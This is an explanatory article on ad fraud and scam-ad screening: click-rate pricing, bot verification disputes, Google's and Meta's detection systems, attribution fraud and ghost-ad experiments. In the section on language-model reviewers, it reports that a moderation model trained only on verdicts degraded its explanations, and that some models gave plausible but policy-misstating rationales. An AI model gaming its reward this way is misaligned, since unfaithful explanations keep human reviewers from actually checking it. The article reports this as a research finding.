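The fake click adds 4 cents to the bill instead of 80, because it lowers the price of the next real click. The 4 cents pay for the extra showing of the ad. In general, the advertiser pays for each showing exactly once, and a fake click changes only when the advertiser pays.

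A more common method, taking the CTR over a fixed number of recent showings, doesn't have this property. An attacker can click heavily for one such period and stop for the next. The heavy clicking begins while the estimate is still low and the price high, and by the time the price has fallen, the attacker has stopped. If λ is the genuine CTR and ε the share of showings that are fake, the advertiser's average cost per showing rises by a factor of about

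(1/2 + 1/α) × ln(1 + α), where α = ε ÷ ((1 − ε) × λ).

With a genuine CTR of 5% and one showing in five fake, α is 5 and the advertiser pays about 25% more per showing.

The proof assumes that there is one ad place, the same advertiser keeps winning it, and the runner-up's score stays the same. Real auctions break all three assumptions. Even without fraud, the simple estimate can cause the winner to change. If B bids $1.00, its score falls below 4 cents after more than 25 showings without a click, which happens more than a quarter of the time at a true CTR of 5%. Averaging over more clicks makes this rarer. If the page shows several ads, an attacker can click on the runner-up's ad instead, which raises the runner-up's score and therefore B's price.

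Squashing also weakens the protection, because the price then falls by less than the estimated CTR rises. Even in theory, the method protects advertisers only from fake clicks, not fake showings, and the botnet's operators could still have been paid for 1.5 billion fake showings. A platform therefore still needs filters, but it can choose an estimation method that limits the damage from fake clicks the filters miss.

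### Outside verification

Tuzhilin suggested that independent companies could audit clicks, because they don't profit from invalid ones. A large verification industry now does this, mostly for ads on websites and in apps. The Media Rating Council, an industry body that accredits measurement companies, distinguishes two kinds of invalid traffic. "General" invalid traffic includes search-engine crawlers and other bots that can be identified by routine checks, such as comparing traffic with lists of known bots and data centers. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic includes bots that pose as people and takes more advanced analysis to find. A verifier can advise an advertiser not to bid for a suspicious showing, or remove it from the bill afterward.

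In March 2025, *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a report by the advertising analytics company Adalytics, cast doubt on how well this worked. Adalytics examined records from three crawlers that visit websites for purposes such as research and security. Every visitor in these records was a bot, so Adalytics didn't have to guess which were human. It found that the bots had been shown ads from thousands of brands over at least five years, including some ads whose code referred to verification companies' bot-avoidance products. One verifier, Integral Ad Science, appeared to label 17% of visits by openly declared bots and 77% of visits by other bots as human. In some cases it had recognized the bot, but an ad appeared anyway.

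DoubleVerify (2025), another verifier that Adalytics criticized, replied that advertisers don't pay for such showings because it removes them from the bill afterward, as the Media Rating Council's standard requires. The standard doesn't require verifiers to block them in advance. DoubleVerify reviewed the report's 115 examples and found no sign that it had measured 62 of them. It claimed to have detected every bot in the cases where it still had full data. It also objected that over 90% of the examples involved URLScan, a security scanner that doesn't identify itself as a bot by default.

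That objection corrects the impression that most of the examples involved openly declared bots. It's weaker as a defense of the product, because DoubleVerify itself says clients rely on it to catch undeclared bots such as URLScan. DoubleVerify says it blocks URLScan in most cases, and that less than 0.3% of all showings may involve general invalid traffic that gets past its advance filters. Adalytics' sample can't refute that figure, because it contains only bot visits and so doesn't show how common bots are. But DoubleVerify's figures come from its own data, and its reply doesn't explain the results for Integral Ad Science.

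The dispute over billing is harder to settle. Adalytics reports that some clients' logs and invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. The trade publication AdExchanger found it unclear whether the affected advertisers had paid. To find out, an auditor would have to match individual bot visits to final invoices, after any refunds. Both companies in the dispute also have a commercial interest in it, since Adalytics sells its own audits.

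*BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) reports that BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 advertising platforms, has since begun offering those audits to the companies that supply it with ad space. The audits are voluntary, so the suppliers with the most to hide can decline. Advertisers also still use the established verifiers. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify's revenue rose 9% in the third quarter of 2026, which shows continued demand but not that the filters catch more bots.

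### AI agents and the meaning of a valid click

Adalytics found that some of the bots in its clients' logs were crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. The existing rules easily cover these crawlers, since a crawler gathering text won't buy anything. An AI agent that shops for someone is harder to classify. If a person asks an agent to book a hotel and it clicks on a hotel's ad, the click comes from software but could lead to a sale.

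The definitions in this section differ on whether a click is invalid when an agent makes it while booking a room for a user. The Media Rating Council lists non-human traffic among the reasons to treat activity as invalid, and its examples include automated browsing. Tuzhilin quotes an older Google definition that covers clicks made artificially, only to create a charge and with no possibility of a conversion. That wouldn't include the agent's click. Stitelman and colleagues prefer to ask whether a user intended the visit, but the agent's user intended to book a room and may never have heard of the hotel.

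Behavior is also a less reliable sign of fraud when AI agents do the shopping. An agent working for a real customer may open dozens of pages in a minute from a data center, much as a click bot does. If platforms reject all automated clicks, hotels get some customers free and the platform loses the fee. If they accept clicks from any software labeled as a shopping agent, click sellers will label their bots the same way. A platform could require proof that each agent acts for a real account holder, and limit how many clicks each account can generate. But an agent might still click on ten hotels' ads to make one booking, and the hotels would have to decide what those clicks are worth.

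## Detecting and blocking dishonest advertisers

Filters for fake clicks don't stop scam ads, because real people click on them, hoping to get a cheap designer handbag or an investment with guaranteed returns. Platforms therefore also try to identify dishonest ads and keep them out of the auction.

### Why a lower ranking isn't enough

A ranking penalty makes a bad ad more expensive to show, but some scams can afford it. Suppose a fake investment site takes $1,000 from one visitor in 50. Each click is worth $20 to the site's owner, who can outbid a hotel that earns $2 a click even if the platform cuts the scam's score by 80%. An advertiser using a stolen credit card doesn't care about the price. DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud*, studied two years of records from Microsoft's search engine Bing and found that the highest-spending fraudsters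 regularly paid tens of dollars per click.

Click rates don't separate scams from honest ads. On Bing, most fraudulent ads drew slightly fewer clicks than honest ones, and only the biggest spenders' ads drew slightly more. Ranking by clicks therefore holds back clumsy scams and helps the more skillful ones, which do most of the damage. The top tenth of fraudulent advertisers received more than 95% of all clicks on fraudulent ads. Personalized ads can make this worse. The Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham learned from Meta's internal documents that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest.

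Signals collected after the click can also miss ads for counterfeits. A buyer who is pleased with a fake handbag, or never finds out it is fake, has no reason to leave the page quickly or hide the ad. The company whose brand the seller copied bears the loss.

Blocking an honest business's ad by mistake does more harm than ranking it one place too low, because the business may lose all the customers it gets through the platform. A screening system has to rarely block honest ads and rarely let dishonest ones through.

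### How Google sorted ads in 2011

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey et al., 2011) describes the system Google was using at the time. A crawler fetched billions of landing pages, and many statistical models scored each ad on features such as its wording, the landing page's layout and redirects, and the advertiser's account. The system automatically blocked or allowed ads that the models classified with high confidence, and it could send the rest to trained experts.

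A detection model's precision is the share of the ads it flags that are dishonest, and its recall is the share of dishonest ads that it flags. Automatic blocking requires very high precision, so Google tried to raise recall without lowering precision.

The rarity of dishonest ads makes this difficult. If 10 ads in 10,000 are dishonest, a model that calls every ad honest is right 99.9% of the time. Google got better results by training on pairs, each made up of one dishonest ad and one honest ad. The model gives each ad a score s, and its penalty for a pair is

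max(0, 1 − (s_dishonest − s_honest)).

The penalty is zero only if the dishonest ad scores at least one point higher than the honest ad it is paired with. A model that gives every ad the same score is therefore penalized on all 99,900 pairs. At the precision Google required for automatic blocking, this method raised recall by as much as 15% over an ordinary classifier of the same type.

Google trained a separate model for each kind of dishonesty, such as counterfeits, phishing (imitating another site to steal personal information) or hidden charges. It trained each model only on ads of that kind and honest ads, because an ad can be dishonest in more than one way. If the counterfeit model were trained on every other kind of ad as well, a phishing page would count as an example of a page that doesn't sell counterfeits, even if it did.

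Some kinds of dishonest ads were too hard for a single model to detect. For these, Google used a coarse model to remove clearly honest ads, then specialized models to examine the rest. Suppose a million ads include 1,000 dishonest ones, and the coarse model passes on 990 of these along with 5% of the honest ads. The specialized models then examine about 51,000 ads, and the dishonest share rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 50. The specialized models can't catch the ten dishonest ads that the coarse model removed, so Google tuned the coarse model to pass on anything that might be dishonest. Using two stages improved recall considerably at high precision, although the published curves are rescaled to hide the actual rates. Google didn't use more stages because tuning them took too much manual work.

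Experts could also write rules by hand. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact, but experts could use them to respond to a new kind of attack within minutes of discovering it. That speed makes the rules more valuable than their share of the impact implies, since a statistical model can't learn about an attack until somebody has labeled examples of it. Rules don't adapt when advertisers change tactics, so Google monitored each one and removed those that had stopped working. To replace rules with models quickly, experts searched for examples of the new attack and labeled the ads that a rough first model classified with the least certainty, often needing only a few dozen labels.

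### Choosing which ads people review

Google needed its experts to decide hard cases, supply training examples, spot new tricks early, and measure how often the whole system was wrong. The best ads to review for one of these purposes are seldom the best for another. Reviewing only suspicious ads catches many offenders but leaves the ads that the models rate as safe unchecked. A random sample gives unbiased error rates, but the experts then waste most of their time on good ads.

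The engineers first tried to combine these purposes into one score for each ad, but couldn't work out how to weigh them against each other. Instead, they divided the ads in each language into new ads, recently blocked ads and all others. They then split each group into bins by estimated risk and decided how many ads to review from each bin, always including some from every one.

In the following invented example, experts have time to review 500 of 100,000 ads, and pick them at random within each bin.

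| Estimated risk | Ads in bin | Reviewed | Found dishonest | Estimated dishonest ads in bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98,000 | 200 | 1 | 490 |
| Middle | 1,800 | 200 | 40 | 360 |
| High | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 121 | 1,010 |

The experts find 121 dishonest ads, whereas a random sample of 500 would contain about five. Ads in the middle bin are the most useful training examples because the models are unsure about them. The platform can also calculate error rates from these reviews if it weights each one by the number of ads it represents. A reviewed ad from the low-risk bin represents 490 ads, and one from the high-risk bin represents two. With these weights, about 1% of all ads are dishonest, compared with 24% of the reviewed ones. If the platform automatically blocked the whole high-risk bin, precision would be 80% but recall only 16%.

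Nearly half of the estimated dishonest ads are in the low-risk bin. The estimate for that bin is based on a single dishonest ad, and finding a second would have doubled it. A platform that wants to know what its models miss therefore has to spend a good part of its budget reviewing ads that look harmless.

Users also see some ads far more often than others, and a scam with 9,000 showings matters more than one with 100. Google used a method called priority sampling to choose ads within a bin. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each ad, divides the ad's showings by that number to get a priority, and picks the ads with the highest priorities. In this example, it picks two ads out of five.

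| Ad | Showings | Random number | Priority | Picked | Showings it counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 9,000 | 0.60 | 15,000 | Yes | 9,000 |
| W | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1,250 | No | – |
| X | 600 | 0.25 | 2,400 | Yes | 1,250 |
| Y | 300 | 0.90 | 333 | No | – |
| Z | 100 | 0.50 | 200 | No | – |

The highest priority among the ads left out, 1,250, is the cutoff. The platform counts each selected ad as having its actual number of showings or the cutoff number, whichever is larger. X's priority had a 48% chance of exceeding the cutoff (600 ÷ 1,250), and dividing its 600 showings by 0.48 gives 1,250, which makes up for the times when X would have been left out. If X is dishonest and V is honest, the platform estimates that dishonest ads account for 1,250 showings in this bin. Any one estimate can be inaccurate, but over many draws the estimates average out to the true figure. Popular ads are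 almost certain to be reviewed, while obscure ones still have a chance.

Google previously drew a separate sample for each purpose. Sharing one sample increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and cut the time to compute unbiased error rates to about a tenth, at no extra cost.

### Checking the reviewers

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the experts' judgments. Google tried cheap labels from crowds of online workers, but the quality was too low because reviewers had to know intricate policies and recognize clever deceptions. It hired and trained specialists instead. Senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of each junior reviewer's decisions, and an independent group of senior experts checked the results again.

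Professional reviewers can still lose sight of what ordinary users care about, so Google also asked large panels of users, similar to crowdsourcing, how they perceived the ads. The panels consistently agreed with the reviewers overall. Users could do this task because they only had to report their own impressions. But their agreement with reviewers is weak evidence about the most convincing scams, which are designed to make a good impression.

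Sculley and colleagues also considered bounce rates, but rejected them for judging single ads because they were too noisy. By the time a scam ad has enough clicks for a reliable bounce rate, users may already have fallen for it.

### Cloaking

Re-rating doesn't help if the junior and senior reviewers both see a different page from the one users see. With cloaking, the advertiser's server uses clues such as the internet address, the type of browser and the link the visitor followed to guess who is visiting. For example, it sends a harmless page about vitamins to a search company's data center, but sends the scam to a phone user who has just clicked the ad. An advertiser can also replace the page after the platform has approved it.

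Platforms respond by checking pages again after approval and by making their visits look like those of customers. Google's 2011 system also saved an ad's features when an expert judged it, so the models wouldn't learn from a page the expert had never seen.

Repeated visits help when the scam appears only some of the time. If a cloaked page shows its scam on one in five of the platform's disguised visits, a single visit will probably miss it, but ten visits have an 89% chance of catching it. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), a study from Meta, uses several captures of each landing page and counts the ad as misleading if any capture looks misleading. But each capture is another chance to misjudge an honest page. If software does this 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, ten captures would flag 18% of honest ads.

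If two captures of a page differ, that is a good reason to send the ad to a person for review, along with all the captures. The difference doesn't prove cloaking, because honest websites also vary their pages by country, device and time of day.

### New accounts and identity checks

Blocking advertisers accomplishes little if they can return the next day under another name. In a study of Bing, more than a third of new advertiser accounts were fraudulent, rising to more than half near the end of the study. Bing caught many of them quickly. About 35% of the accounts it shut down had never shown an ad, and most of the others lasted less than eight hours after posting their first one. But if a fraudster earns $400 in those eight hours and another account costs $20, they will keep coming back.

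Bing made fraud harder by blacklisting the websites, payment cards and phrases that fraudsters had used. Fraudsters responded with new web addresses and odd spellings, such as "C0ACH" with a zero for the handbag brand Coach. The most successful ones survived by using bids and keywords that resembled those of honest advertisers. Some paid very large bills over long periods, which suggests that their cards weren't stolen. DeBlasio and colleagues conclude that searching for unusual behavior could do little more to detect fraud.

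A change of policy worked better. In one quarter, 14 fraudulent advertisers spent more than $100,000 each, and 11 of them sold technical support over the phone for hundreds of dollars a call. Bing had prohibited them only from falsely implying a connection with another company, a violation that is often hard to prove. It then banned all ads for third-party technical support, and fraudulent spending in that category collapsed. No other measure in the two years had such a dramatic effect, although honest support firms presumably lost their ads too.

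Platforms can also limit how much a scammer can earn from a new account before being detected. In 2023, Google introduced a policy that restricts the reach of advertisers it doesn't know well, according to Search Engine Land. This also slows down honest newcomers.

Identity verification makes each new account harder to get. The platform asks for documents such as an ID or a business registration, so it can recognize a banned person who applies again. Without verification, a banned advertiser on Meta's platforms can sign up again with a new email address and a made-up name, according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In Meta's internal tests, mandatory verification in Taiwan and Singapore immediately reduced scam ads there by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports drops of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but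 these figures reflect several measures, including fines, a reporting portal and the government's own AI system for scanning ads, so the drops can't be attributed to verification alone.

Some of the scams moved to other countries. When an advertiser targeted several countries but wasn't verified for Taiwan, Meta's system showed its ads more often in the rest. A test in one country therefore overstates the benefit to users worldwide. Meta also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, but verifying them wouldn't necessarily halve it, because dishonest advertisers are less likely to submit documents.

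Scammers can also borrow or buy somebody else's identity. A reporter writing in Taipei Times (2025) obtained several Meta ad accounts through resellers to test whether scam ads would run. The reporter could not choose Taiwan or Singapore because of their verification rules, but could choose the United States, Britain and the EU. Resellers working with Meta's official partners were also supposed to get extra protection, with a person reviewing any flagged ad before its removal. This review protects honest customers from the software's mistakes, but it also gives scammers more time before their ads are removed.

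Google began moving toward verifying all advertisers in 2020 and had verified over 90% of them by 2025. In Australia, verified advertisers accounted for 98% of the ads people saw in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Google still suspended 594,000 advertiser accounts there that year. Somebody still has to judge what an ad promises, because verification only identifies who is paying for it.

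### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can read an ad and a written policy together, so they can apply a rule without thousands of labeled examples. The main obstacle at first was cost. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google used a language model to look for sexual content in 400 million ad images from one month. Software picked images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a bad record, then removed duplicates and took a varied sample. The language model reviewed only about 400,000 images, or one in a thousand, and the system copied its decisions to near-identical images.

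This method found about twice as many violations as an older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the impressions of image ads that broke this policy. But unlike sexual content, which is visible in the image, a scam may be apparent only from the landing page. The selection also favors ads that resemble earlier violations, so a new kind of violation from an account with no past violations could go unreviewed. Google's older practice of reviewing some ads from every risk bin protects against this.

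Meta's system compares the ad with its landing page. One model describes both in words, and a second uses the descriptions and the policy to classify whether the page delivers what the ad promises. Training rewards the first model when its descriptions lead to the right classification. On about 2,000 ads with labels corrected by experts, the system caught 93% of misleading ads and wrongly flagged 19% of honest ones. A general model that only had the policy in its instructions wrongly flagged 48% of the honest ads.

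The published rates imply that about three-quarters of the test ads, after weighting, were misleading. That share is probably far higher than among all ads, so the test may have used ads already under suspicion. If only 1% of 100,000 ads were misleading, the same error rates would produce 930 correct flags and about 19,300 false ones. Ordinary honest ads should be easier to clear than suspicious ones, which would reduce the false flags. But a model with error rates close to these should still send ads to reviewers instead of blocking them itself.

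Ahmed and colleagues also trained a detector without any real misleading ads, using a model to write misleading versions of honest ones. It did almost as well as the detector trained on real cases. This could shorten how long a platform depends on handwritten rules, at least for scams that somebody has thought to describe.

The supply of expert reviewers still limits content moderation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that new reviewers at Meta typically train for a couple of months, then produce a few hundred labels a week. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often needed only a few hundred labels to match ordinary training on tens of thousands. But when Meta rewarded only the correct verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and sometimes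 became meaningless. Some training methods also produced plausible explanations that fitted the verdict but misstated the policy, so a human reviewer who relied on them wouldn't really be checking the model. To address these problems, Meta also rewarded the quality of the reasoning.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends that models handle easy cases and people handle those that need judgment, a division of labor much like Google's in 2011. Platforms also use models to correct ads. *R^3* (2026) describes software that rewrites the text of video ads to comply with the rules, and warns that general models often miss subtle violations. Rewriting helps an honest advertiser who has used a forbidden phrase, but making a scam's wording compliant doesn't stop it from deceiving people.

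By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new ads in its main search format and blocking harmful ones on submission, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Gemini is Google's family of AI models. But instant review also lets scammers, who now use AI to write ads in bulk, learn immediately which versions pass.

### Why removal counts don't show what remains

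Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts that year. The table compares these figures with those for earlier years, as reported by Google and the trade publication PPC Land.

| Year | Ads blocked or removed | Advertiser accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.5 billion | 12.7 million |
| 2024 | 5.1 billion | 39.2 million |
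| 2025 | 8.3 billion | 24.9 million |

Google associates 602 million of the 8.3 billion ads with scams, up from the 415 million that Search Engine Land reported for 2024. Many of the others broke different rules, such as those on trademarks or the use of personal data. Counterfeit goods were the smallest category, at about 513,000 ads. Counterfeits may be rare on Google, or its systems may seldom detect them.

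The 45% rise in scam-related removals is just as ambiguous. Scammers may have submitted more ads, or Google may have caught a larger share of them. PPC Land reports that when Meta tested facial recognition to find scams that used celebrities' pictures, it detected and removed more than twice as many fraudulent ads. That increase could have happened without any change in the number of scams. Resubmissions also inflate the count, since one scammer who resubmits a blocked ad a thousand times adds a thousand removals.

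Google attributes the fall in suspensions to greater accuracy, and says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. Total suspensions fell by only 36%, so the wrongful share must have fallen too, by roughly two-thirds if both figures cover the same period. But Google doesn't publish the number of wrongful suspensions, and it can count only the mistakes it discovers, for instance when an advertiser appeals.

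Google also words the report's best-known figure in two ways. In one place, it says that of the ads it blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. In another, it says that it blocked "over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". The first statement covers only ads that Google caught. If another 2 billion violating ads had run unnoticed, the first statement would still be true, but Google would have blocked only about 80% of all violating ads before they ran.

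Fraud that a platform discovers late gives some idea of how much it misses. DeBlasio and colleagues found that Bing identified a good deal of fraud only after more than 90 days, and estimated that their own figures might understate fraudulent activity by a factor of two or more. To measure how many dishonest ads remain, a platform can sample the ads users saw, including those its models classify as safe, and have experts judge them using pages fetched without revealing that the platform is the visitor. Google's 2011 method does most of this. The platform could then estimate the share of ad showings that are dishonest, with a margin of error. Users and regulators would learn far more from that estimate than from the billions of removals, and an outside auditor could check it by re-rating part of the sample.

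## Paying for sales instead of clicks

Screening removes some dishonest ads, but an advertiser with a real product can still write a misleading headline. Platforms made this less profitable by letting advertisers bid for conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups. The advertiser states how much a conversion is worth, and the platform predicts which showings of the ad will lead to one.

### Bidding on a predicted sale

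For each search, the platform multiplies the value of a sale by the predicted chance that a click will lead to one. It enters the result as the advertiser's bid for that click and runs the auction as before. Suppose advertiser A from the earlier examples is a hotel that earns $40 on each booking. With its honest headline, one visitor in 20 books a room. The misleading headline triples the clicks, but none of the extra visitors book. The figures are per thousand showings.

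| A's headline | Clicks | Bookings | Bid per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 1 | $2.00 | $40 |
| Misleading | 60 | 1 | $0.67 | $40 |

When A chose its own bid of $2.00 a click, the misleading headline scored $120 and beat advertiser B's $50. Now that the platform sets the bid according to expected sales, the headline gains A nothing, and B keeps the top place. But bidding on sales doesn't help when the sale itself is harmful. A subscription scam that signs up one visitor in ten converts better than the hotel, so the platform bids more for it.

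Sales are also much rarer than clicks, so measuring A's booking rate as precisely as its click rate takes about 20 times as many showings. A big change takes fewer showings to detect. If the platform still assumes that 5% of A's visitors book, it expects 15 bookings from 5,000 showings of the misleading ad. It gets about five, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But if two-thirds of guests normally book more than a week after clicking, an honest ad would also have only five of its 15 bookings after a week, so the platform would have to wait longer to tell the two ads apart.

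The platform also relies on advertisers to report their sales. An advertiser that pays per sale can save money by hiding some of them, at least until the platform detects the lower sales rate and reduces the ad's score. An advertiser that pays per click has less reason to lie, because inventing sales would make the platform bid more of the advertiser's own money.

Some advertisers now report profit margins as well as sales. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* describes a Meta option that optimizes for profit, so a $20 item with a good margin can count for more than a $30 item with a poor one. The advertiser has to give Meta its margin on each item, which is sensitive information to share with a company that also sets the terms of the ad auction.

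### Claiming credit for a sale

Attribution means assigning credit for a sale to a particular ad. A common rule credits the last ad the buyer clicked, if the click came within a set number of days before the sale. Once payment depended on attribution, people who had sold fake clicks could earn more by faking a conversion or taking credit for a real one.

The easiest conversion to fake is a lead, the contact details of a supposedly interested person. In *NetQuote v. Byrd*, a 2007 case in the federal court in Colorado, the insurance-quote site NetQuote sued over hundreds of made-up quote requests that a man working for a rival had submitted through its website. NetQuote sold such requests to insurance agents. The motive was to hurt a competitor, but a website owner who earns a commission on each lead can submit fake ones for profit. An advertiser can protect itself by paying only for leads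 that become customers, but it then has fewer conversions to learn from and gets them later.

Many shops pay affiliates, website owners who earn a commission when visitors they send buy something. The shop identifies these visitors by a cookie it sets when they follow the affiliate's link. In cookie stuffing, a dishonest affiliate makes browsers load the shop's page invisibly, so that people who never clicked anything carry the affiliate's cookie. If one of them later buys something from the shop, the affiliate earns a commission. The buyers are real, so checking for fake customers doesn't expose the scheme. Shawn Hogan, one of eBay's highest-earning affiliates, pleaded guilty to wire fraud over such a scheme and went to prison.

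App developers often pay for each installation that follows a click on an ad. A fraudulent app already on the phone can detect when a new download begins and report a click on an ad for it before the installation finishes. A cruder method is to report huge numbers of fake clicks and wait for some of the supposed clickers to install the app on their own. Uber's 2017 complaint against Fetch, an ad agency, alleged that ad networks had used fake clicks to claim installations. Uber said that when it suspended the campaign, total installations hardly fell, and installations it could not trace to an ad rose by nearly the number the ads had supposedly produced. A complaint is weaker evidence than a guilty plea, but suspending ads to see whether total installations fall is a good test that any advertiser can run.

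### Sales that would have happened anyway

An ad can also get undeserved credit without any fraud, if the platform shows it to people who were going to buy anyway. The number of conversions an ad caused is called its incrementality. To measure it, the advertiser needs a holdout group that doesn't see the ad.

Suppose 1,000 people see an ad and 50 of them buy, while 45 buy in a holdout group of 1,000 people who don't see it. The platform credits the ad with 50 sales, but the ad caused only about five. If the ad cost $100 and each sale brings in $10 of profit before that cost, the platform's report shows $500 of profit. The ad actually brought in about $50, so the advertiser lost about $50.

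Automated bidding can make this worse, because a system that maximizes credited sales targets likely buyers. Among 1,000 regular customers, perhaps 300 would buy without the ad and 302 with it. Among 1,000 newcomers, perhaps 10 would buy without it and 25 with it. The system shows the ad to the regulars and is credited with 302 sales, although the ad caused only two of them. Showing it to the newcomers would have caused 15.

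The best-known evidence that this happens comes from experiments at eBay, which the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis describe in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). In 2012 eBay stopped advertising on searches containing its name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but continued on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary results, so eBay had been paying for visitors who would otherwise have clicked the free link below the ad.

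eBay then turned off its other Google search ads, on terms such as product names, in about 30% of U.S. regions for 60 days. Sales barely changed. The researchers estimated a return of −63%, or about 37 cents of profit for every dollar spent, although the margin of error was wide. A conventional analysis of how spending and sales moved together had put the return above 1,000%. The ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, whom the ads didn't influence.

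Few companies are as well known as eBay, and a shop that nobody has heard of may get no visitors without ads. Results differ even among famous companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Home Depot lost revenue in 2020 when it turned off paid search in some markets. The public version of the opinion omits the figures, so the result is hard to compare with eBay's. The lost revenue also doesn't show that the ads were profitable. An advertiser that keeps half of its revenue as profit before ad costs makes only 75 cents from an ad that brings in $1.50 for every dollar spent.

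### Why returns are so hard to measure

In the example above, the difference of five sales could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 19 sales either way. The advertiser would need about 28,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

Real campaigns usually need far more. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) showed this with 25 experiments that large U.S. retailers and financial firms had run with Yahoo. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most of the retailers' experiments counted purchases in shops as well as online. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. People spent an average of $7 with the retailer during the campaign,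 but most spent nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75.

The standard error of the difference between two groups of N people is the standard deviation times √(2/N). With a million people in each group, that is about 11 cents, so an effect of 35 cents is easy to detect. With 100,000 in each, it is 34 cents, and an advertiser would miss the effect about three times in four, even though the campaign was quite profitable.

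Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could do so for a 10% return, and the most precise would have needed seven times as many people. The typical estimate of the return had a 95% confidence interval about 100 percentage points wide, so a measured return of 20% would be consistent with anything from a 30% loss to a 70% gain. Spending more on each person also makes a given return easier to detect, because the same return then requires a bigger effect. The experiments involved large, established companies, and Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products.

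Collecting more data without an experiment doesn't solve the problem. If showing an ad costs half a cent and a sale earns $30, the ad breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, that difference would be 600 times the effect the advertiser is looking for. Even a half-point difference would be 30 times the effect, and targeting is meant to produce such differences. Yet Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a large supplier of advertising data, who in 2008 called measurement "straightforward" and described comparing the purchases of people who had and hadn't seen an ad. That method had produced a supposed improvement of 300%.

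In an internal document from 2017, cited by the district court, Google staff wrote that there was "no good sense, both within Google and outside" of what different kinds of advertising really returned. Another document said that the "overwhelming majority" of advertisers were no closer to measuring those returns, and that the few with the resources to build models got results that were "all over the place". At the trial, a Google executive testified that measurement had since improved a good deal, partly because of AI. Both accounts may be right, since the documents were six years old by then.

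Poor measurement also puts advertisers at a disadvantage in the auction. A company that can't tell a 50% return from breaking even is unlikely to notice when the price of a click rises by 5%. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as you would expect if few of them knew what their advertising returned.

### Recording who would have seen the ad

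Part of the noise comes from people who never saw the ad. An advertiser can randomly split a website's users into two groups and target the ad at only one, but perhaps 3% of that group will be online at the right moment and see the ad after it wins the auction. The comparison still includes purchases by the other 97%, although the ad can't have affected them. If their spending varies as much as everyone else's, the experiment needs about 33 times as many people as one that compares only the 3% with people in the other group who would have seen the ad.

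Those counterparts are hard to find. The older solution was to show the holdout group a charity's ad and compare the people who saw it with those who saw the real one. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains that somebody has to pay for the charity's ads, and that the method fails when software chooses the audience. In its example, the real ad is for expensive shoes and the charity rescues sea turtles. The software learns to show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it, so the experiment compares people who like shoes with people who care about turtles.

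With ghost ads, the platform runs the auction for a holdout user as if the shoe ad were competing. If the shoe ad wins, the platform records a "ghost" showing and displays the ad that would have appeared without it. The advertiser then compares people who saw the shoe ad with people who had a ghost showing. This comparison is also more useful than the one with charity ads, because holdout users see what would run if the shoe company stopped advertising, including some ads from other shoe companies.

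Sometimes the platform only proposes an ad, and the website can refuse it. The platform would then record ghost showings for ads the website would have refused. Johnson and colleagues therefore had Google's system predict, for both groups and before the real auction, whether the shoe ad would win. They compared the people in each group for whom it predicted a win, whether or not the ad appeared, and adjusted for the cases where it didn't.

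They tested this on retargeting, which means showing ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's site. These people are especially likely to buy anyway, so retargeting is a good place to look for undeserved credit. For an online sports retailer, the ads raised purchases by about 11%. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, later reported 432 experiments on Google's display network, with a median increase in conversions of 8%. At that rate, the ads caused about one in 14 of the conversions among people who saw them. A report that credited the ads with all of those conversions would have exaggerated their effect about fourteenfold.

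### Bidding on caused sales

Ghost ads measure a campaign's effect after it has run. Meta also lets advertisers bid on that effect. Its Incremental Attribution setting aims ads at people they are likely to persuade. The setting became available worldwide in June 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta tests profit-based ROAS optimization for advertisers* (2025). It doesn't need a new holdout group for each campaign. AdExchanger reports that Meta trained the system on data from thousands of past campaigns and uses it to estimate how many conversions a new campaign causes.

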